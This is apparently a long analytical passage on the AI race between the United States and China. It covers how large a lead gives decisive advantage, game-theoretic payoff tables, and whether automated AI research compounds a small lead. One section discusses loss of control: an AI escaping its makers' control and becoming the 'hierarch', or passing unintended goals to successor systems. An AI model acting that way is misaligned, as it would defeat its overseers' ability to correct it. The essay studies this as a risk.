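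Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask how large a lead would have to be to give one side a decisive strategic advantage. They imagine ranking AI systems by numbered levels of capability. People who favour racing often seem to assume that at some level an AI system would let its owner dominate everyone else, including a rival just one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think dominance may require a much wider gap. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29.

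The gap in capability levels between two countries is the lag in months multiplied by the leader's monthly pace of progress. If the leader advances one level a month, a rival six months behind trails by six levels. If the leader advances two and a half levels a month, the same rival trails by 15 levels, which in this example is enough for dominance. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has defined such levels or located the threshold for dominance. But a lead that stays at a few months could still become dangerous if progress sped up enough.

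A rival can also close the gap by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale, where the top level means withstanding the most determined operations by well-resourced states. Observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would probably take much longer than a few months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state falling behind might resort to sabotage or even missile strikes. Such attacks might well keep the leader from getting too far ahead, but they would hardly be a reason to think short leads make rivalry less dangerous.

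### When racing stops being the best choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their case against racing as a game between two states. Racing here means making speed the main goal of AI policy, at some cost to safety. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and change the payoffs as they develop their argument. The table gives the payoffs to one state, and the game is the same for its rival.

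| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race brings catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not be able to dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers stand mainly for an order of preference, and the authors warn against putting much weight on their exact size.

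The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the dominant strategy, meaning that a state does better by racing whether or not its rival races. The catastrophic risks in the second row make a mutual race worse, but racing remains dominant, so both states race and end up with a payoff of 1.

The third row accounts for short leads by lowering the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant, but it is still weakly dominant. A state gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, and racing still gets it 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. It should therefore race unless it is certain that its rival will not.

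Holding back becomes clearly better against a rival that also holds back only in the fourth row, where it yields 5 and racing yields 3. The game is then a stag hunt, and with these payoffs a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. In these tables, doubts about dominance do not end the case for racing unless cooperation also brings benefits.

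The third row may understate how much short leads weaken the objection, however, because it reduces the winner's payoff but leaves the loser's at 0, the same as before. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that losing would be much less frightening if the winner couldn't dominate, since the loser might catch up. Suppose a state left behind gets 1.5. If its rival holds back, the state still gets 3 whether it races or not, but if its rival races, the state now gets 1.5 by holding back and 1 by racing. So holding back is never worse than racing and sometimes better, even before counting any benefits of cooperation. This assumes a mutual race is worse than a temporary lag, which seems reasonable if racing is dangerous and a lead is hard to use.

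The fourth row depends on k being fairly low. Under Grieco's formula, racing alone is worth 3 + 3k, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again once k exceeds two-thirds.

### When a brief advantage is enough

Premise 2 is weakest for actions that need only a brief advantage. The conversion times below are rough judgements and vary greatly depending on what a state wants to do.

| Use of a lead | Likely conversion time | What could outlast the lead |
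|---|---|---|
| Disarming a well-prepared nuclear power | Perhaps never achievable | Dominance |
| Rebuilding the defence industry | Years | Larger and better forces |
| Seizing disputed territory with existing forces | Weeks or months | Control of the territory |
| Breaking into computer networks | Days or weeks | Stolen secrets and hidden access |

An intruder can copy plans or install a hidden way back in before the victim's defences improve. The advantage in hacking tools might disappear within months, but the stolen information would remain useful for longer. The British and American government tests found Kimi K3 far behind the best US models at hacking.

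Fearon recognises this problem. He says one side could greatly strengthen its conventional operations, at least for a short time, if it alone could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling the enemy's command networks. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. He also gives the example of China using AI-enhanced targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If such an attack succeeded within three weeks, it would not matter that the United States could match the technology nine months later.

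If both sides have penetrated each other's networks, neither can be confident that a complex operation will work, and Fearon thinks this could slightly discourage attacks. He also guesses that AI will favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground and better targeting makes that more dangerous. But in either case, whichever side has the advantage first could still surprise the other.

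Nuclear deterrence also gives less protection to interests that a state considers important but not vital. So the argument for a low k is strong when a state fears conquest, but much weaker for disputed territory and secrets held on computers.

### When the lead persists

Premise 3 treats each capability separately, but a long project can benefit from a series of short leads. Engineers on a five-year weapons programme can switch to the best model available each year. If their tools are always nine months ahead of their rivals', their country may finish first even though no tool stays exclusive for long.

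How much this matters depends on how much the better tools help. If they make the engineers 10% faster throughout the five years of work, the weapon arrives about five and a half months early. The country has then turned a short lead in AI into a short lead in weapons, which may not be worth much. If the tools make the engineers 50% faster, the weapon arrives 20 months early, long enough to train with it and perhaps use it. Scores on AI benchmarks provide little evidence about which figure is closer to the truth.

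A country might also profit from a persistent lead without fighting. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Miller follows the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner in arguing that when states divide something they might fight over, one side can only get a better deal if the other gets a worse one. His example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India. It confirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed after the war of 1962, so India got less than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed. A country that stayed ahead in AI for years might obtain better terms in many such negotiations. But the lead would help only if it made some threat more believable, and in the Powell example State B could extract nothing once the losses from war had become too great.

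### Realists who plan for the worst

Most of the evidence for the argument is about probability. Fearon thinks a disarming strike is unlikely to work, and Ding and Dafoe think states are unlikely to turn AI into dominance quickly. Whether these judgements should reassure a realist depends on the kind of realist. Stephen Brooks, in *Dueling Realisms* (1997), divides realism into two branches. Neorealists, such as Waltz and Mearsheimer, assume that states respond to the mere possibility of attack. Postclassical realists, as Brooks calls the other branch, assume that states weigh how probable an attack is and will accept some risk for a large enough benefit.

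Neorealists defend worst-case planning on the grounds that war can destroy a state, nobody can be sure of another government's intentions, and a state's own defences are its only real assurance against attack. Brooks replies that none of this forces a rational state to plan only for the worst. Good defences are expensive, and a government facing little danger might sensibly spend the money on something else. He concludes that the worst-case assumption accounts for most of what neorealists attribute to anarchy.

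To persuade a strict neorealist, critics of the realist objection would have to show that nobody could use a six-month lead, not just that it will probably be useless, and they can't. A postclassical realist can weigh the risk against the benefit, but the risk may still be greater. Suppose an agreement gains a state 6 units but adds some chance of a defeat that would lose it 1,000. If the state multiplies the loss by its probability, it should refuse once the added chance exceeds 0.6%, so showing that defeat is unlikely may not be enough to justify the agreement.

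Brooks identifies a second difference, in how states weigh the short term against the long term. Neorealists expect states to put immediate military security ahead of long-term goals, including economic growth, whenever the two conflict. Postclassical realists think states often trade some security now for greater economic strength later. Slow conversion should therefore reassure neorealists somewhat, because it delays harm and they give less weight to distant harm, but a sudden cyberattack is the kind of immediate threat they fear. Postclassical realists should worry less about an improbable attack and more about which country adopts AI faster over the next 20 years.

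Leaders' beliefs may matter more than either theory. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AGI to do, whether or not they are right. A government convinced that its rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage will have a high k even if Fearon is correct.

Worst-case planning does not clearly favour refusing an agreement, either. A government that signs might help a rival gain a decisive capability, but one that refuses might face the same rival with the same capability, no inspectors and less time to make its own systems safe. Since both choices may end in disaster, planners have to ask which disaster is more likely.

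## Whether automated AI research would make a small lead grow

The argument that short leads do little harm assumes that a current lead in AI does not make later leads larger. Automated AI research is the main reason to doubt this, because it would give the leader better researchers as well as better products. Gains in AI would then be cumulative in Matthews's sense.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive". He argued that a few months could then separate systems at roughly human level from ones well above it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes this passage and several like it.

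In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar argument for US export controls on chips. In a passage that 404 Media quotes, he wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most advanced models, at least for a time. Because AI can eventually help make smarter AI, he argued, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

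Aschenbrenner and Amodei both hedged, Aschenbrenner by starting his sentence with "if" and Amodei by speaking of "at least the possibility" of a durable advantage. In an early pitch deck, which Amadori and colleagues also quote, Anthropic predicted more boldly that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. Nothing like that had happened by late 2026, when most estimates still put China less than a year behind, though the prediction was about the period after those models.

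### The feedback loop and r

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems that are better and faster at research amount to a larger research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Other technologies have had similar loops. Better computer chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips, but this has not made progress in chips explosive.

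Whether a small lead would grow depends on how strong the loop is. Each improvement enlarges the AI workforce, but it also uses up an idea, and the next idea is usually harder to find. Software efficiency is how much work AI can do on a given set of chips. Researchers summarise the balance in a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

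The table shows what follows if AI does all the research, the number of chips stays the same and no work is duplicated. In that case, doubling software efficiency doubles the AI workforce.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Months taken by successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

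When r is 1, the workforce grows as fast as the difficulty. Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows, but does not stop, when r is below 1.

Behind this is a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

rate of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is software efficiency, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if researchers never duplicate one another's work and lower if they do. A higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, so the rate of progress is proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). Growth is faster than exponential if that exponent is above 1, which means that λ is greater than β, or equivalently that r = λ/β is above 1.

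### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability exactly six months after the leader. The gap in capability between them at any moment then depends on how capability grows. In the last four rows below, capability follows the formula 1/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity.

| Growth of capability | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
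|---|---|
| Triples every year | 1.7 |
| Grows thirtyfold every year | 5.5 |
| 1/(T − t), one year before T | 1.5 |
| 1/(T − t), six months before T | 2 |
| 1/(T − t), three months before T | 3 |
| 1/(T − t), one month before T | 7 |

In the first two rows the ratio is constant. Exponential growth by itself increases the absolute difference but not the ratio, so it only partly supports a view described by Amadori and colleagues, that any gap can only grow because progress compounds exponentially. The ratio rises once if growth jumps from threefold to thirtyfold a year. It keeps rising only if growth is faster than exponential or the lag lengthens.

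Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the 1/(T − t) pattern appears when the rate of progress rises with the square of capability. In the equation above, that would require that ideas never get harder to find. Any r above 1 also makes the ratio grow without limit as T approaches, though T may be much further away. Researchers use the formula to describe the period before something stops this growth, and few if any expect capability to become infinite.

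Ord thinks something would stop the acceleration from automated AI research fairly early. Each new system must be designed, trained and tested before it can help build the next one, which takes what he calls the generation time. He proves that capability cannot shoot up to infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. That seems unlikely, because although an AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, training a new model takes months, and a new way of printing chips can take decades. Ord finds it more plausible that progress would speed up as machines replaced people, settle at a faster exponential rate, and finally level off.

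Generation time also determines how many extra rounds of improvement a lead allows. If each round takes three months and makes a system 1.5 times as capable, a six-month lead allows two extra rounds, which make the leader's system 2.25 times as capable as its rival's. If each round takes two weeks and brings the same gain, the same lead allows 13 extra rounds, and the leader's system is nearly 200 times as capable.

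A lead can become more important even without an intelligence explosion. Ord gives the example of automation that makes everything happen ten times as fast. A follower six months behind would then be missing what used to be five years of progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbered levels of capability illustrate this possibility, and a milder version has already happened. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A six-month lag equals 7 points at the faster rate and 3 at the slower one.

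All these ratios depend on the scale used to measure capability. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, which is logarithmic, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. "Seven times as capable" has a clear meaning only for something countable, such as how many automated researchers a country can run on its chips.

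### Estimates of r

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates r at 1.07. Software efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings, while the research staff of leading labs has grown about 2.4-fold, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives 1.07.

Tadepalli compares this with estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The last column of the table illustrates how a six-month lead would change under each central estimate. It assumes that AI does all the research without duplication, that chips are fixed and that software efficiency initially doubles in six months, so the leader's software starts out roughly twice as efficient as the follower's. The column gives the ratio between the two after the leader's efficiency has doubled ten times, to about a thousand times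 its starting level.

| Estimate by | Field | r | Range | Leader's efficiency as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.2 |
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 2.8 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 8.5 |
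| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 89 |

For a country's lead, how far r is above 1 matters more than whether it passes 1, which people often treat as the line between safety and explosion. At 1.07, each doubling takes only about 4% less time than the one before. The thousandfold improvement takes four years, and the leader's advantage grows from about twofold to less than threefold. At 1.89, the same improvement takes less than two years and leaves the follower almost hopelessly behind. Below 1, the follower gradually draws level with the leader, even if it stays the same amount of time behind. Duplicated work would move all these results closer to the starting ratio.

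We cannot tell from the data which of these rows applies. Only one range lies wholly above 1, and Tadepalli's own range runs from a rapid slowdown to a very rapid acceleration. The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. Using that figure in Tadepalli's calculation would raise r to about 2.1, though the two studies do not measure efficiency in quite the same way. But Tadepalli counts only staff as research input, and labs have also been buying many more chips for experiments. If some of the past progress came from those chips, r for research labour alone is lower.

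Tadepalli also argues that a high r is not enough. Earlier models treat many weak researchers as equal to one strong one, which implies that a lab could replace a leading researcher with enough first-year computer science students. In Tadepalli's model, AI must learn to do new kinds of research task as well as do the old ones more cheaply. Otherwise the tasks that still need people hold up all the rest. This second condition looks easier to meet. Tadepalli's central estimate, based on how quickly AI systems have learned to complete longer tasks, is 3.45, and anything above 1 is enough.

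Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible values for each input, and both conditions held in 49% of the runs. As Tadepalli says, that figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. It also doesn't account for the possibility that labs might run short of chips for training or experiments.

### What AI adds to research so far

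AI already speeds up its own development, but by less than it speeds up engineering. A 2026 forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast and overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because research also requires experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data. If the leader alone had this overall speed-up, it would gain about two months on its rival in a year, which would noticeably extend a six-month lead but not transform it.

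In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI progress would accelerate without extra people or chips if each additional point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual effect at about 9%, based on engineers' reports. They think it has been rising, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

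They left open how good AI is at deciding which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) have since tested this in *TasteVal*, using eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, but a separate AI agent always wrote the code, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and kept the best human attempt at each problem. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced Nvidia chip.

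The best experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. At the newer rate, a model six months behind the leader needs four times as much computing to get as far, rather than the third more it would have needed at the older rate.

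This is the best direct evidence that a short lag in models can become a large gap in research ability, but it has limits. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores without adjusting for how much computing each model had used, they found no acceleration. Scores relative to the experts had doubled about every 15 months throughout. The problems were also unusual in giving a quick and reliable score for each attempt. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, lost about half its efficiency, though the test was too small to rule out chance.

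None of the 540 AI submissions that were categorized contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most people and most of the better AI runs combined existing methods. The test shows that AI can do this sort of research very efficiently, but it did not measure whether AI could keep making progress once the known methods had been used up, or choose which problems deserve attention.

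Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into Cunningham and colleagues' model and found that progress would sustain itself across most of the plausible range if AI directed every experiment and labs spent nothing on human researchers. If people still received a third of the research budget, progress would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions. If experiments also took more than about 30% of the budget, it would not sustain itself under any of them. A lab could therefore automate most of its research without progress becoming self-sustaining.

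Data from inside the labs suggests fast progress but doesn't show its cause. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing to recent gains. Kaplan adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had generally assumed. OpenAI has published a graph of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, see a remarkable acceleration in it over the past year or so. Automated AI research may explain some of that acceleration, but better data, more chips and human ideas could produce the same curve.

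### Limits on chips and ideas

Automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. If a lab doubles its AI workforce but cannot run more experiments, many of the new researchers will have to wait. Cunningham and colleagues list shortages of human labour, data and training compute as further possible bottlenecks. Better judgement, which TasteVal measures, reduces the number of experiments needed, since a researcher who picks them twice as well needs half as many. But it cannot remove the need for experiments, and Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

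A shortage of chips would make an intelligence explosion less likely, but it would not necessarily help the follower. The number of automated researchers a country can run is proportional to its software efficiency times its number of chips. A follower with software half as efficient and a third as many chips has one-sixth of the leader's automated workforce. As long as the United States has both the better models and most of the chips, a chip shortage will probably slow China more than the United States. If China had enough chips to make up for its weaker software, it could keep pace.

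Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improvement could produce a durable lead, but they doubt that it would. They argue that diminishing returns are normal in technology, and that in AI each further gain from scaling requires multiplying the resources used. They expect the final limits to be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, where China may have the advantage because it is expanding its power supply quickly and leads in making solar panels.

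Arbel and Tokson are right about diminishing returns, but these don't rule out a growing lead. Every estimate of r already allows for ideas getting harder to find, and most central estimates are still slightly above 1. The scaling rule mainly describes using more computing with a given method, whereas the feedback loop works by finding better methods. Arbel and Tokson also understate their own case when they say that a durable lead would require exponential growth. The requirement is stricter, because exponential growth with a constant lag only keeps the ratio between leader and follower constant.

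A country that can build power stations faster will do well in a contest that lasts ten years, but they will help it little if the decisive software improvements happen in eight months, because it would barely have had time to build them. China's industrial advantage is therefore a good reply to people who expect a slow build-up, but a weak one to Aschenbrenner, who expects a fast one.

### Copying, theft and the follower's own loop

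A follower rarely has to repeat all the leader's research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold each year. Six months after a breakthrough, a follower might therefore need only an eighth to a quarter as much compute. This probably explains much of how Chinese labs have stayed so close with fewer chips. If algorithms matter as much as Kaplan reports, a leaked method is also more valuable than it used to be.

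Automating AI research could make catching up harder. If a lab's best model were most valuable as a researcher, the lab might keep it inside the company. Rivals would then have no outputs to train on and would have to rely on leaks, hiring or theft, and their lag could grow even if their own researchers made no mistakes.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A country that stole the leader's weights would get an automated researcher as well as a product. But if it had a fifth as many chips as the leader, it could run only a fifth as many copies, and it would fall behind again unless it could steal the next model too. If the leader's models improved every few weeks, spies would have more to steal, but each stolen copy would go out of date sooner. Theft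 therefore protects a follower best if it can keep stealing new models and has plenty of chips to run them.

Arbel and Tokson add that competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. They are right that the lead shrinks if r is below 1. But if r is above 1 and both countries follow the same path, the follower accelerates in the same way six months later and stays behind until the leader slows down.

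Ord expects the leader to slow down eventually. Suppose progress follows 1/(T − t) until the leader hits a ceiling a week before T. At that moment, the leader is 27 times as capable as a follower six months behind. It is still 14 times as capable three months later, and about five times as capable after five months. The follower closes the remaining gap in the sixth month.

The follower catches up in this case, but only after facing a far stronger rival for most of half a year. Whether it catches up soon enough depends on what the leader can do in those months, including whether it can stop the follower's programme. A follower that expected this might also try to stop the leader first. A lower ceiling would make the interval much less dangerous. If progress stopped three months before T, the greatest ratio would be 3.

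### If the leader loses control of its systems

The dominance argument assumes that a country can control the systems its automated researchers build. According to Amadori and colleagues, disagreement over this assumption separates people who expect one state to dominate from people who expect humanity to lose control. If the leading country cannot control its AI systems, the advantage belongs to them rather than to the country. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with superintelligence could end international anarchy by ruling over the others, but that an AI which escaped control "might itself become the hierarch".

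Fast research automation makes control harder. Ord warns that it may speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, which has to wait for people to deliberate and respond. Larger jumps between models also leave less chance to learn from the failures of moderately capable ones. If a model had goals its makers did not intend, it could pass them on to every later system it helped to build. Kaplan, whose company is among the leaders, says developers must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, given the uncertainties.

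Careful checking uses up the lead. If a lab finishes a round of improvement every month and then spends another month testing the result, it moves half as fast as it would without the testing. A six-month lead gives the leader a total of six months to spend on safety before rivals catch up, but a government that believes r is far above 1 will be reluctant to use any of that time, since each month seems so valuable. The belief that a small lead will grow may therefore make losing control more likely, even if the belief is false.

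The risk of losing control of an AI system also changes what a state should fear from a rival. A controllable system benefits the rival, possibly at the state's expense, but if the rival builds a system that nobody can control, both countries lose. A government therefore has a reason to want its competitor to be careful, however much it values being ahead.

### A software gap and a gap in national power

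A growing lead in AI does not guarantee a growing lead in power. Amadori and colleagues treat the two as separate steps in the dominance argument. Automated research first has to produce a lead in AI that nobody can close, and the leader then has to turn that lead into a decisive strategic advantage.

The software might also improve in ways that matter little outside the lab. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broader ones that the rest of the economy uses. AI learns most easily when a computer can check its answers. Ord suggests that current methods might remain weak at tasks without such a check, even with unlimited computing power. These tasks presumably include judging an opponent's intentions and organising an army, so a country could be far ahead in automated AI research but only slightly ahead in these abilities.

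Physical work sets another limit. A weapons programme might need 20 months of design and 40 months of building, testing and training. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the programme finishes 18 months early. Making design 100 times as fast saves less than two more months, because the building, testing and training still take 40. Most of the growth in the software gap therefore has little effect on when the programme finishes.

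Proponents reply that AI would also speed up the other 40 months, by running robot factories and simulating tests. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that AI could well bring a century of technological progress in a decade. This is possible, but people would still have to build the first robot factories at ordinary speed. Aschenbrenner himself expects superintelligence to leave older militaries hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". If it takes that long, a lead of a few months is decisive only if the gap stays open for years or the leader uses the first months to stop its rival from continuing. Keeping the gap open requires a high r, limited copying and no early ceiling.

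Hacking needs the least physical work, and new research can be put to use there soonest. A brief burst of automated research could therefore change the balance in cyber operations well before it changed the number of ships, missiles or factories on either side.

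## Whether a close contest makes states race harder

Even if automated research never turns a small lead into a large one, a close contest could change how both states behave. Each may spend more and check its systems less carefully because either could still come first. Or both may decide that the extra effort is not worth it because neither can pull far ahead. Researchers have built models that support each view, and the events of 2025 and 2026 offer a weak test of them.

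### Effort when rivals are level

The economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied races for a patent, which goes only to the first firm to finish. In their 1985 model, effort always produced progress, so a firm that fell far enough behind gave up, and the leader could carry on as if it had no rival. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they added luck and found that the follower made less effort than the leader, and that effort rose as the gap between them narrowed.

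An invented example shows why. Two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, which goes to the first to make two breakthroughs. For each breakthrough, each rival decides how much to spend, and its chance of making the breakthrough equals its share of the total spending.

| Breakthroughs so far | One rival spends | The other spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 16 | 16 | 33 |
| 1–0 | 14 (leader) | 5 (follower) | 19 |
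| 1–1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

When the leader is ahead 1–0 in breakthroughs, the follower spends little because a breakthrough would only bring it level, and it would then face the most expensive stage of the race. The leader can therefore spend less too. Total spending is more than two and a half times as high at 1–1, when the next breakthrough decides the race.

AI is only partly like a patent race. A firm that loses a patent race gets nothing, but a country that comes second in AI can copy much of the leader's work and still use AI throughout its economy. This makes falling behind less discouraging, and Chinese labs have trailed American ones for years without any sign of giving up. The benefits still open to the country in second place also make coming first less valuable, which should lower everyone's effort.

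### Safety when rivals are level

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how a race affects AI safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

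Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower is content to lose as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which works out as:

s ≤ Δ/e

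The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. Below that cap, halving the lead halves the safety level, and when the teams are level, neither takes any precautions.

Sensitivity to relative gains makes this worse. Suppose a country gains 80% as much from a rival's safe win as from its own, and then applies Grieco's formula to the difference.

| k | Enmity e | Safety with a lead of 0.1 | Safety with a lead of 0.2 |
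|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 14% | 28% |

A lead of 0.2 removes all the risk when k is 0, but little more than a quarter of it when k is 2.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that teams are less safe when they know more about one another's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, both teams choose a safety level of 50% if neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety averages 33%. Public benchmarks that show two countries are level could therefore do some harm, although later work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggests that changing what rivals know can also promote cooperation.

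Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that Armstrong and his co-authors do not explain why teams invest in the race in the first place. The trade-off between safety and speed may also be less strict in practice, because a lab that cannot rely on its own models will have trouble selling them or using them for research.

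### Leaders and followers

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race that unfolds over time and gives the leader and the laggard different choices. Both build up knowledge at a rate that depends partly on chance, and some of the new technologies turn out to harm everyone. The first to build transformative AI gets a large reward, and the other suffers a loss. The leader can offer to share some discoveries if the laggard stays out of the most dangerous research.

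Whether rival states can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them. If small advances in AI are worth little by themselves, a leader can persuade a laggard not to compete once the laggard is far enough behind. If small advances are worth more and the rewards of finishing first are high, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader into a deal. Stafford and Trager conclude that when the rewards of finishing first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. Presumably a laggard that is nearly level has too good a chance of winning to hold back, and a leader that is far ahead sees no need to offer anything.

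Paying the laggard to stay out of the race often fails in cases where sharing knowledge with it works. A leader that gets far enough ahead can stop paying, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the money. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. If this is right, a fairly short lead can help an agreement last. But nobody knows whether a six-month gap between the United States and China is too small, too large or about right.

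### When each side accelerates

Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, model two countries in identical positions. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. One of them is certain to build AGI first, and that country gets A while the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

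A country that accelerates alone improves its expected payoff, before counting the risk, by:

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If g is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If g is less than c, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the same structure as a stag hunt. In the table, A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, so g is 1.2.

| Choices | Payoff to this country if c = 1 | Payoff to this country if c = 2 |
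|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 7 | 7 |
| Only this country accelerates | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Both accelerate | 6 | 5 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 4.8 | 3.8 |

When c is 2, a country does best to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. In general, this threshold is g divided by c. Concern about relative gains raises the threshold, because Grieco's formula multiplies A − B by 1 + 2k. When k is 1, g rises from 1.2 to 3.6, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma even when c is 2.

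However large c is, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because the danger is there anyway and holding back would only lower its chance of being first. This follows from the assumption that one fast country creates as much danger as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second fast country added to the danger. In this example, if the added danger lowered each country's payoff by more than 1.2, holding back would be better even against a rival that was accelerating.

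In another version, the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI, and in the meantime they earn something from lesser advances. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If each country has to keep to one pace throughout, both can hold back only when:

((1 − p)/p)(g − c) < C − F

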